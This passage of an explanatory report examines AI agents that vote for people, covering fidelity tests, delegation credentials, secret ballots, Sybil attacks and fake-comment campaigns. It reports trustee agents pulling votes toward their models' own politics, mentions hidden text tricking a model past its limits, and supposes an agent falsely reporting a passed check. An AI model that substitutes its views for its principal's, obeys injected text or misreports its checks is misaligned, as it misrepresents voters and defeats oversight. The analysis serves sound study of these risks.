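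The change varied widely between groups. Votes for Republican profiles agreed with the default 19% of the time under the delegate model and nearly 62% under the trustee model. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. The models' judgments of what was good for people closely resembled their own default politics, and the votes cast for people who disagreed with those politics moved furthest from those people's views.

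The trustee agents showed a benefit on subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on all of these subjects, the models' defaults already matched the experts' views. The agents may have reasoned their way to better answers, or they may have drifted towards their defaults, as they did on other subjects. The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it included no subjects on which the models' defaults contradicted the experts.

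The voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether the agents had served them well. The models are also no longer current, so the exact figures may not hold today. But the two larger models moved further from the delegate votes than the two smaller ones, so more capable models may not solve the problem. If a model favours insulation by default, trustee agents could turn many of the cooperative's 90 no votes into yes votes, and the provider could sincerely believe it was helping.

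### How well agents predict individual people

*Training AI to Govern for Us* is the organisers' account of a small test in a class at Stanford's business school. About thirty students voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would later be used as a test. They then explained their views to an AI agent, which stored them in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, used the file to vote on the same proposals. The agents matched their students on 62% of the votes on average, compared with about 50% expected from flipping a coin.

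Two agents matched on all ten. One belonged to a student who noticed that the agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, and told it to ask ten questions she would find really hard. The other student had the agent challenge his answers, which turned the interview into a debate.

The organisers put the odds of two perfect scores by coin-flipping at roughly 1 in 4,600, but the agents were more accurate than coin flips. If thirty agents each had a 62% chance of getting any given vote right, two or more would get all ten votes right in about one class in 38. A single agent that is right 74% of the time would do so about once in twenty attempts. Ten votes are therefore too few to show that either method works, and the organisers want repeated tests.

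Another problem with the score is that the students had voted before they talked to their agents. If the debate changed a student's mind, the test would mark his agent wrong for voting as he now would. On many issues the participants weren't sure what they thought, and at times they felt that Claude was doing the thinking for them.

Research on digital twins often reports higher figures. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people, and these agents are usually described as 85 or 86% accurate on a general social survey. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that, because people don't always repeat their own answers, the researchers asked them the same questions again two weeks later and divided each agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If Ana repeats her answers on 80% of the questions and her agent matches her answers on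 68% of the questions, the agent scores 0.85.

On this measure, agents with both interviews and survey answers scored 0.86, those with only interviews 0.83, and those with only demographic facts 0.74. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the score was 0.66. Another project, Twin-2K-500, has more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts its accuracy at 71.7%, or 87.7% of the human benchmark, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. Comparing an agent with a person's own consistency is fair, since no agent can predict that person's whims. But the board counts ballots, so it also needs the raw accuracy, before it is divided by the person's consistency.

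Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited Twin-2K-500 participants to 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, and compared each participant's answers with those of their twin. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
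|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The hundreds of answers did not make predictions significantly more accurate than the 14 demographic facts did. They helped somewhat with telling people apart, which the correlation measures, but even a correlation of 0.20 is weak. An accuracy of 75% is only two percentage points above the 73% that a model reaches with no information about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, likewise warns that a model can keep its average error low by staying close to what most people answer.

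Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used newer models and a long-running Dutch survey. They built profiles from people's answers before 2023 and predicted the same people's later answers. On the larger set of questions, GPT 5.4 gave exactly the right answer 48% of the time with no personal information, 51% with background facts, and 53% with a profile and the person's most relevant past answers. Many questions had more than two options, so these figures aren't comparable with Stanford's 62%, but they show that personal information raised accuracy by about five points.

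The kind of question mattered more than the choice of model. The agents came closest to the overall spread of human answers on stable subjects such as politics, values and family, which is encouraging for voting. Looking up relevant past answers helped more reliably than any other design change. Before voting on insulation, Ana's agent should therefore look up what she said about heating rather than rely on a general summary of her. The evidence on summaries is mixed, though. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summarising Park's interviews barely reduced accuracy, but summaries of the Twin-2K-500 answers did worse than the full record.

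### Whom the agents get wrong

An agent can be accurate on average because it serves typical people well, even if it serves others poorly. Fulay and colleagues warn that models may predict some groups better than others, though they cite Park's finding that rich personal information reduces this bias. Jia and colleagues found no large differences by gender, age or household type. They did not compare people by income or political affiliation, the two characteristics for which *From Delegates to Trustees* found big shifts. The five distortions that Peng and colleagues found in digital twins include stereotyping and unequal accuracy between groups.

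Agents may represent unusual people worse than they represent any demographic group. Jia and colleagues found that their agents did worst for people with rare patterns of answers and on questions where opinions varied widely. Comparing results for young and old people won't reveal this, since both groups contain typical and unusual people. In the cooperative, an agent that always votes yes is right for the 110 members (55%) who favour the levy and wrong for all 90 who don't.

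Agreement with the majority is a poor sign of representation. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads a DAO proposal, the forum discussion and market data, and picks an option. On 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, while the average human voter was on the winning side 76.6% of the time. They take this as support for the agent's potential as a "representative".

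It is hard to say whom the agent would represent, because it had no preference profile and its instructions were to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth. It could also see how the vote was going, although it matched the result almost as often (91.7%) without that information. Most of the proposals were not close, and in the median case the winning option had 99% of the voting power. On 156 contested proposals, where the winning side had 60% or less, the agent matched the result only 54.2% of the time.

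The comparison with human voters is also misleading, because a person who votes against the majority lowers the human average even though she has represented herself accurately. By the same measure, the cooperative's members would score 55% on the levy, because 110 of the 200 were on the winning side. An agent that always joined the majority would score 100% and misrepresent the 90 members who voted the other way. Capponi and colleagues have shown that a model can usually predict what a DAO will decide. To show that it can represent a member, they would have to compare its votes with hers, particularly when she loses.

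### How much the principal cares

Neither a yes-or-no answer nor the model's probability measures how much the vote matters to Ana. If the model gives her a 0.55 chance of voting yes, she may be nearly indifferent, or she may have a strong opinion that her profile doesn't mention.

When the Stanford students' agents later bargained with one another, one agent changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. She suspected she had taught it what she believed but not how strongly. An agent that can trade votes needs information about which positions its principal would give up. An agent that only votes should also consider how much she cares about an issue when deciding whether to ask her. For example, Ana may want her agent to ask her about the levy even when it is 80% sure of her answer, but to vote on the colour of the stairwell without asking when it is only 60% sure.

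Weighting ballots by importance also changes the fidelity score. Suppose Ana's agent gets only the levy wrong out of ten ballots. Its plain accuracy is 90%. If Ana divided 100 points among the ballots by importance, giving 55 to the levy and 5 to each of the others, its weighted accuracy would be 45%. Giving her a fixed number of points is better than asking her to rate each ballot separately, because it prevents her from rating everything as very important.

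### What errors do to the result

Now suppose that all 200 members use agents, each with the same chance *p* of voting correctly, and that one agent's mistake makes no other mistake more likely. The expected number of yes votes is 110*p* + 90(1 − *p*), because some agents for the 90 members who oppose the levy will vote yes by mistake. The levy needs 101 yes votes to pass.

| Errors | Correct ballots, on average | Expected yes votes | Chance that the levy passes |
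|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 110 | 100% |
| 10% of all votes, independently | 90% | 108 | about 96% |
| 38% of all votes, independently | 62% | 102.4 | about 61% |
| 15% of yes votes become no | about 92% | 93.5 | about 3% |

Independent errors partly cancel out. They shrink the majority but don't favour either side, so a larger group is more likely to get the right result. With 20,000 members divided in the same proportion, the levy would almost certainly pass even at 62% accuracy, but the agents would still cast about 7,600 ballots against their principals' wishes.

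The agents in the last row get more ballots right than those in the second, but the levy nearly always fails because all the errors go the same way, as in the earlier example where eleven shared mistakes defeated it. This could easily happen without any bad intent. Many members might have told their agents to keep costs low, and a model that gave this phrase too much weight would misjudge what all of them wanted when the bill was 4,000 euros.

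The agents' errors are unlikely to be independent when most of the agents run on the same few models. If a single model served everyone and misread one proposal in ten, its average accuracy would be 90%, but it could get all 200 votes wrong on a proposal it misread.

### What a fidelity test should report

Before the cooperative lets agents vote, the provider should state which standard its agents follow and test them against it. For a delegate agent, this means having members vote on proposals the agent has not seen, before they see its answers. Some members should vote again two weeks later to show how consistent they are. If the interview with the agent might change their minds, members should vote both before and after it.

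In the report, the provider should compare the agents' accuracy with that of simpler methods on the same ballots: always voting with the majority, using only demographic facts, and running the same model with no profile. If the profile adds only a point or two, the agents are mostly casting a typical member's vote. The provider should report results separately for close proposals and for members in the minority, because easy ballots can hide failures there. It should also break results down by income and political opinion, where members agree to disclose them. Finally, it should give the accuracy weighted by what members said was important, and state how often the agents declined to vote, since an agent can look accurate by skipping the hard ballots.

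The most useful figures for the board are the share of yes votes that became no, the share of no votes that became yes, and how often many agents made the same mistake together. The board can use them to rerun the count under its own rules and see whether the errors would change a close result.

A small pilot won't be enough. Among 20 members, about 11 would favour the levy, and the fault that defeats it in the table would change one or two of their votes, too few for anyone to notice. If the same 20 people each voted on 15 old proposals, the board would have 300 ballots to compare and could much more easily see a consistent lean towards no.

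## Proving whom an agent speaks for

An agent's accuracy is of little use to the cooperative if the board doesn't know whose agent it is. To the voting system, the agent's ballot is only a message from another computer: "Yes to the insulation levy, on behalf of Ana." Anyone who knows her name could send one. Verification of representation means checking three claims about such a message:

1. Eligibility: a particular person who may vote stands behind the agent.
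2. Authority: that person gave this agent the power to cast this vote.
3. Agreement: this particular vote reflects her view.

Existing technology can prove that a person is eligible to vote and that an agent is authorized to act for them about as well as a bank can establish who has logged in. It can't prove that the person agrees with the agent's vote unless they confirm it themselves.

In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo report that people commonly share their passwords with agents. This makes even eligibility hard to check. If Ana shared hers, the board would see an ordinary login, so it couldn't apply special rules to agents. If she later disputed a vote, the board couldn't tell whether she or the software had cast it. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier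 and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

### Signatures and verifiable credentials

A digital signature relies on two linked numbers, called keys. Ana's phone keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed this exact text. If someone later changes "repairs" to "repairs and bylaws", the check fails. The signature does not show that Ana was holding the phone, understood the text or acted freely.

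A verifiable credential is a signed statement about someone, such as "the holder of this key is a member of the cooperative". *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) describes three roles: an issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps it, and a verifier decides whether to accept it. The cooperative could both issue Ana's membership credential and verify it when she votes. It would check that the signature is its own, that nobody has altered the text, that the credential is still valid, and that whoever presents it controls Ana's key.

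Digital files are easy to copy, so the server checks that whoever presents a credential also has its private key. It sends a new random number, which the holder signs with the key. A thief who has copied the credential but not the key can't produce this signature. Many agents instead carry "bearer tokens", which work for anyone who has them, like cinema tickets.

Some credentials let Ana prove her membership without revealing her address or age. They don't by themselves stop one person from holding two memberships under different names, a problem that personhood credentials address.

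In a delegation credential, Ana has to name the agent she is authorising. She needs an agent identifier, a code unique to that agent. The model's name is not enough, because dozens of members may use the same model.

### How authenticated delegation works

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. It is meant to let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for what it is trying to do.

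Their design extends two widely used systems. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one program limited access to another without sharing her password, so that a calendar app can read her flight bookings, for example. OpenID Connect adds a way for a login service, such as Google's, to confirm who she is. The login service need not belong to the company that provides the agent.

Ana logs in, registers her agent with the login service and signs a token, a small digital record that authorises the agent. The agent's provider could handle the registration in the background. The agent can then present three tokens to the cooperative.

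| Token | What it contains | Who issues it | What the cooperative checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about Ana, as in an ordinary login | The login service, which signs it | The signature, and whether Ana is on the members' register |
| Agent-ID token | The agent's identifier and, optionally, its capabilities and limitations | The login service where Ana registered the agent | Whether the token is genuine and belongs to the agent presenting it |
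| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the agent's powers, an expiry date and a place to check for revocation | Ana, who signs it | Her signature, whether the references match, and whether the powers cover this vote and are still valid |

The references can be hashes, which are short codes computed from the other tokens. If somebody tried to use Ana's permission with a different agent, the codes would not match. The delegation token may also include an address for records of the agent's actions.

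This design depends on Ana controlling her signing key. Most people don't have one, so her agent's provider might offer to hold one for her. The provider could then sign a delegation she had never seen, and the board would have no way to tell. A key on her own phone or identity card would be safer, particularly if each use requires her fingerprint or PIN.

### Writing the limits

Ana would probably rather write her limits in ordinary language: "Vote on repairs and the budget until the annual meeting, but ask me about anything over 500 euros." South and colleagues consider such instructions too ambiguous to enforce reliably, and text hidden in a document could trick a model into ignoring them. They propose that a language model translate the instructions into fixed rules, which Ana corrects and approves. Ordinary software then enforces the rules.

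The paper recommends relying mainly on limits to what an agent can access, because files, databases and web addresses are easier to list than all the tasks someone might give it. In the cooperative, this would mean listing the categories of ballot Ana's agent can access.

The translation can still go wrong. A model might match "repairs" to the cooperative's category "building works", which also includes a new roof terrace, and Ana might approve the rules without noticing the mistake. South and colleagues acknowledge that people can miss such errors, and that checking gets harder as the rules get longer.

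The login service may also learn too much about her, because it can see which services her agent contacts and when. South and colleagues note that verifiable credentials can avoid this, since an agent can present them without going through a central login service. Verifiable credentials would take more work than OpenID Connect, though, because OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking access.

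### Ana's vote, with a valid and a revoked credential

Suppose that the cooperative classifies the levy as a repair, and that Ana's agent submits a yes vote on Tuesday evening. Saavedra Martinez writes the verifier's task as a function:

Verify(*C*, π, Δ, *P*, *S*) → true or false.

It returns "true" only if every part is in order. *C* is the set of credentials, such as Ana's membership. π is the proof that the sender controls the right keys. The agent supplies this proof by signing the server's random number. Δ is the chain of delegations, here a single link from Ana to her agent. *P* is the policy, which states whose credentials the cooperative accepts and what the agent may do. *S* is current information about revocations.

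All of these are in order, but the levy costs 4,000 euros, so Ana's own limits require her confirmation. Her phone shows the proposal and the vote, she confirms with her fingerprint, and the server records a yes.

Suppose Ana cancels the delegation on Monday. On Tuesday the agent still has its copy of the token, and her signature on it is still genuine. The server can't tell from the token that the delegation was cancelled, so it has to look this up. South and colleagues propose including in the token the address of a service that reports revocations, but they don't work out how the service would operate.

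One existing method is the Bitstring Status List, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed in 2025. Each credential has a numbered place in a long row of zeros and ones, and the issuer changes Ana's 0 to a 1 when she cancels her credential. The cooperative's server downloads the whole row, so the list's publisher doesn't learn whose credential the server is checking. The server finds a 1 in Ana's place, rejects the ballot and notifies her.

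This fails if the server's copy of the list is old. If the server downloads the list only at midnight and Ana cancels at nine in the evening, her agent can still vote at ten. The server should fetch a new copy before counting each vote, since a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter for a ballot. Ana should also be able to cancel directly with the cooperative. If only her agent's provider can change the 0 to a 1, the provider may be slow to do so for a customer who is leaving.

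### When one agent hires another

Ana's agent might ask a specialist agent to assess the engineer's report on the insulation. In South and colleagues' design, each agent first checks the other's credentials, if necessary through two different login services. Ana's agent then describes in ordinary language what the specialist may do. The specialist replies with a precise version, such as "read-only access to the engineer's report", and either Ana or her agent approves it. If her agent approves it, no person has seen the new permission.

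Saavedra Martinez adds the stricter rule that each link in a chain of delegations can pass on only powers that the previous link contained. If the specialist tried to cast Ana's vote, the server would check both links, from Ana to her agent and from the agent to the specialist. It would reject the ballot unless Ana had allowed her agent to pass on her vote, even if both signatures were genuine.

But the specialist can affect the vote without casting it. If it misreads the report and puts the savings at 50 euros a year instead of 500, Ana's agent may vote no with valid credentials. The server can't detect the error because it only checks who may vote.

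### Why agreement is different

A credential can record Ana's eligibility and her agent's authority because the cooperative has already admitted her and she has already signed a delegation. She may never have thought about this particular vote, so there may be no view for a credential to record. The Stanford students' agents, for example, matched them on 62% of votes. If those agents had carried credentials, the credentials would have been just as valid for the other 38%.

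An agent may show that it went through a valid login without anyone having verified what its user specifically intends. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face-verification software, raised this problem at an industry conference in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

Better proofs about software would help only in part. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for proving that a program ran correctly. Such a proof might show that the agreed model produced Ana's vote from her own profile, and that the provider had replaced neither. But the model could still misread her profile. Xia and colleagues also note that engineers can verify a simple rule-based program against a specification, but that nobody can do this for a 13-billion-parameter language model with current proof systems.

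The remaining option is to ask Ana. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update opinion piece about office software, argues that important requests should require a confirmation the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint. If the agent could press "approve" itself, the record wouldn't show that the person had agreed. The record should also state what the person saw, and the approval should cover only that request. In the cooperative, Ana would approve "yes to the 4,000-euro levy", and the agent could not reuse her approval for the roof terrace.

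Asking Ana to confirm every vote would make her confirmations less meaningful. Fisher and Galluzzo compare frequent requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the victim accepts one without thinking. If Ana gets 40 requests a year and approves them all within seconds, her confirmations are weak evidence of her views. The cooperative would do better to require confirmation only for expensive proposals and changes to the bylaws, and to accept that agents' other votes are predictions.

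### Where standards and public systems stand

By late 2026, many of the parts were in use, but nobody had combined them for voting. Two finished OAuth extensions are particularly useful. Token Exchange lets an agent act for Ana under its own identity, with both identities on record. Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for permission to take one action on one item instead of asking for broad access. Each service defines its own kinds of action, so the cooperative could define "vote on proposal 14", but another cooperative might define voting differently.

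Agents already use OAuth to reach tools. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* explains how the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to software and data, relies on OAuth and OpenID Connect for permission. The same process covers access to a calendar or a voting system, but it doesn't establish whether the bylaws allow agents to vote.

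NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a demonstration project for companies. They listed three possible uses (office work, security and software development) and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. To the cooperative, Ana's agent would be an outside agent.

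The draft drew more than 600 responses, and NIST decided to consider consumers as well. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) then set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet all ten. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration as planned, and the practical guide meant to follow it had not appeared. NIST has finished some narrower work, including final guidelines, issued in September, on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

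The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth and many other internet standards, was also still discussing agents. Its OAuth group held a series of meetings on them in the autumn, but Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard. A later IETF meeting in San Francisco included a "Birds of a Feather" session on tracing what agents do with delegated powers (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The IETF uses such sessions to explore a subject before setting up a working group.

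IETF's *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026) comes closest to addressing the board's questions about eligibility and authority. It is meant to let a system determine whether an agent is legitimate, whether it is acting within its authority, and which person is responsible for it. But it is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, and it doesn't define a protocol that the cooperative could install.

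The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has mainly described the problems so far. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., October 2025), a white paper, discusses agents that delegate to other agents and agents that act for several users. Its six example use cases do not include voting or consultation. In March 2026, a group at the OpenID Foundation told NIST that people and agents expect finer control over permissions than existing systems have implemented.

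Products are further along, mostly for shopping and logins. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a tool from the password manager 1Password that lets the AI model Claude log in to a website without seeing the user's password. It also reports that Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese company, has begun providing credentials for agents that buy things for people.

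In June, the identity company Proof (2026) launched x401, a protocol that lets a website ask an agent who authorised it. The website can request proof of membership or of authority to sign for an organisation, so the cooperative could plausibly use it. Proof's announcement mentions buying, signing and moving money, but not voting. The company planned to submit x401 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards. Fisher and Galluzzo describe the alliance's work on agents as in its early phases.

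DAOs are the main exception, because their software already lets token holders delegate votes to any blockchain address, including one that an AI agent controls. Delegating this way proves authority over the tokens, but an address does not show which person is behind it. Standards for describing the agent itself are mostly unfinished. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents were final.

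### European wallets and powers of attorney

The European Union's 2024 regulation on digital identity requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that stores a person's official identity and other credentials. People will be able to use it to prove who they are and to sign documents with the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. Signing will be free for private purposes. The wallet could give Ana the signing key that most people lack.

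The regulation also includes "powers and mandates to represent natural or legal persons" among the facts a wallet credential should be able to prove, where public registers hold them. A daughter could show that she may act for her father, or a director could show that he may sign for a company. Some countries already have online systems for this. In the Netherlands, for example, a resident can use DigiD Machtigen to authorise someone else to deal with her tax return.

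These arrangements assume that the representative is a person or an organisation. Ana could use her wallet to sign a delegation to her software, but the regulation does not make the software her legal representative.

Consultations may benefit first. A public body that requires electronic identification for an online service must also accept the wallet, so a city would have to accept it on a consultation website where residents must identify themselves. The city would then know that Ana is real and, if it asks for proof of address, that she lives there, but not whether she wrote the comment. The regulation doesn't require any country to offer online voting. Estonia has offered it since 2005, using its national electronic identity, but voters must cast their votes themselves.

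### The conflict with the secret ballot

All these checks connect a name to a vote. This is acceptable where votes are public, as they are in most DAOs, but the cooperative may elect its board by secret ballot. If Ana can't prove how she voted, nobody has much reason to buy her vote, and a bully can't tell whether she obeyed him. She also wants evidence that her agent voted as she told it to, but evidence that convinces her might convince the bully as well. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra named the solution "receipt-free" voting in 1994. A receipt-free system gives voters nothing they could use to prove their votes to someone else.

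Hiding votes from the board is fairly easy. The server can check Ana's credentials, accept an encrypted ballot, and remove her name before anyone decrypts it. Some systems shuffle the encrypted ballots before decrypting them, and others add them up while they are still encrypted, so that officials decrypt only the total. But if the server removes names too early, it can no longer find Ana's ballot if she wants to replace it. Estonia therefore keeps each encrypted vote with the voter's signature until voting ends, then separates them before the count.

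Encryption doesn't hide the vote from the agent that chose it, so a provider that runs agents for sixty members may know how all sixty voted. Ana could avoid this by running the agent on her own computer, but few people will do that.

### Checking a vote without creating a receipt

Benaloh later proposed a way to check that voting software encrypts votes correctly. After the software has encrypted Ana's vote, she can either cast it or have it opened. Opening it shows whether the software encrypted the vote she chose, but an opened ballot can't be cast, so she can't use it to prove to a vote buyer how she voted. The software can't predict which ballots members will open. If it altered ten votes and each had a one-in-two chance of being opened, it would escape detection about once in a thousand times. If members opened only one ballot in twenty, it would escape detection about 60% of the time.

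When an agent represents Ana, she has to do this check herself or use separate software, because a dishonest agent could falsely report that the check had passed. The check also covers only the encryption, so it would not detect that the agent had misunderstood her and chosen the wrong vote.

Estonian voters can use a phone to see how the system recorded their vote, but only for about 30 minutes after casting it. They can also vote again, and only the last vote counts, so someone who pressures a voter and watches them vote can't be sure they won't change it later.

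Agents weaken this protection. A bully could make Ana delegate to an agent he controls, then set it to vote again every ten minutes until the poll closes. She could revoke the delegation, but if the status list used to keep out revoked agents is public, he can look up her credential and see that she disobeyed him.

Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson suggested a stronger defence in 2005. Ana would get one real voting credential and be able to make fake ones that look the same. She could give the bully a fake and her own agent the real one. The system would appear to accept the bully's votes but secretly discard them before the count. The scheme requires Ana to receive the real credential in private and keep it somewhere safe. It also conflicts with the way the cooperative's server sends a notice when it rejects an invalid ballot. The notice warns Ana when something has gone wrong,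 but it would also show the bully that his credential is fake.

Ana's agent is another source of evidence about her votes, because its app may show the instructions she gave it, her profile and a notice of each vote. A designer could let Ana produce convincing false notices, so that a genuine one would prove nothing to anyone else. But the bully could still demand to see the app while the agent is voting.

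Cryptography helps least when Ana sells her vote. A buyer could offer members 50 euros each to use his agent, and every delegation would be genuine because eligible members would have signed it and the agent would stay within its powers. He wouldn't need proof of how they voted, since his own software would cast the votes. The cooperative could ban such payments and limit how many members one provider may represent, but it might not find out who is paying. It could also let members override their agents in private, in a way that neither the agent nor its provider could detect. A buyer would then not know whether the votes he paid for had been changed, but Ana's agent could not reliably tell her what her final vote was either.

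Ben Adida, who created the online voting system Helios, recommended it for clubs and student governments, where coercion is not a serious concern. The cooperative could similarly let agents vote on the levy, if members are content for their votes to be public, but have members elect the board in person, in a booth.

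## Keeping each person to one voice

Ana's credentials show the board that her agent has a principal, but not that she has only one agent or that everyone else on the members' list exists. If an opponent of the levy enrolled 21 invented members and gave each an agent, all 21 agents would present valid credentials, and the levy would fail by 111 to 110.

In a Sybil attack, one party takes on many identities to gain more influence than a single participant should have. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on agent identity, distinguishes this from impersonation. Digital signatures stop a stranger from posing as Ana's agent, but they don't stop him from registering a thousand agents of his own. To deter that, the paper relies on making registration costly.

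Open systems for agents already have this problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for registering and rating AI agents. On the Base blockchain, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the ratings that came with a claimed proof of payment as Sybil activity. The rate was the same for ratings with no evidence, because the system didn't check whether anyone had paid. These are ratings, not votes, and the figures depend on the researchers' detection method, but they suggest that a count means little when one person can easily create many identities.

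### Invented people, borrowed names and willing supporters

An organiser who wants a thousand comments can invent a thousand people, use real people's names without asking, or find a thousand people who agree to let his software write for them. The agency that receives the comments may not be able to tell which he did.

Inventing people is fraud because the organiser claims support that doesn't exist. Using real names without consent deceives the agency in the same way and also harms the people named. A woman who supports a clean-air rule could find her name in the public record under a letter opposing it.

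Sending letters in people's names is ordinary mobilisation when those people have agreed to it. Unions, churches and environmental groups have handed out form letters for decades, and AI mainly makes the letters cheaper and more varied. But people have to agree to both the position and the sending of the letter, and ticking a box to enter a prize draw isn't enough. Even when the support is real, an organiser who varies the wording so that the letters look like separate efforts misleads the agency about how much trouble people took. A line in each letter naming the organisation that wrote it would fix this without the agency having to throw any letters away.

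### The net-neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited public comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. An investigation by New York's Attorney General found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, Axios reported in *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

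The Daily Beast reported that about 8.5 million came from a campaign that the largest broadband companies had paid for. A 19-year-old college student in California submitted 7.7 million of another 9.3 million fakes, using automated software and made-up identities. He wanted to keep the rules, so there was large-scale fraud on both sides.

The industry campaign had hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021), these companies copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that the people had agreed to join the campaign. One company used information stolen in a data breach. Checking that each named person existed would have caught the names the student made up, but it would have missed many of the industry's comments because they used real people's names.

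The FCC had not verified who was commenting. After the agency did not answer requests for details, James's predecessor, Eric Schneiderman, set up a website where people could search for their names and report misuse, as Pullen (2017) described in *Fortune*. Such a site can uncover the misuse of real people's names, but not comments from invented people, because there is no one to report them. James published her findings in 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal.

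Three lead generators had to give up $4.4 million in penalties and profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. The broadband companies paid nothing because New York Attorney General Letitia James found no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, political scientist David Altman (2026) proposes strict liability for anyone who funds or runs large fake campaigns with AI, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove knowledge. This would close the gap, but it would be better to base liability on the use of false or unauthorised names than on the use of AI. Otherwise, a charity might hesitate to use AI for letters that its members have approved.

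Schneier on Security (2021) pointed out that investigators caught the 2017 campaign because it was crude, and that AI can now produce comments that look genuine. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, sent 1,001 computer-written comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and he then told the agency so that it could remove them. In a separate test, people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell his comments from human ones.

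### The Southern California air board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against two rules that would have set sales targets for electric heaters and charged manufacturers a fee on gas ones. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) that more than 20,000 opposing comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Public affairs consultant Matt Klink ran the campaign.

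South Coast AQMD's online comment log contains two very large batches of opposing comments, with 9,331 received on 13 March 2025 and 14,369 on 3 June. CiviClick's name doesn't appear in the log, but the total of 23,700 fits Klink's account of two rounds of outreach. Supporters of the rules also sent comments in bulk, with one batch of 1,685 and two from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, of 936 and 624.

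Whether AI wrote the opposing letters is disputed. CiviClick offers clients AI writing tools, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the Los Angeles Times after the story appeared that AI had not written them. Whether the people named had agreed to the letters mattered more for the board.

Staff had reasons to doubt the messages. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, and that one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing his own agency's rule. A shared address doesn't prove fraud, since a platform may send letters for people who asked it to, so staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that those three might have forgotten. The district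 concluded that it couldn't judge the whole batch from so few replies.

The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, calling all the comments fake. It reports that a majority of respondents denied sending the comments but omits that this was three people out of five.

CiviClick could have settled much of this by showing when each person agreed and what text they saw. Clevinger declined to explain how the company found and contacted people, citing confidentiality agreements. An agency could require organisers who submit comments in bulk to keep such records and hand them over on request.

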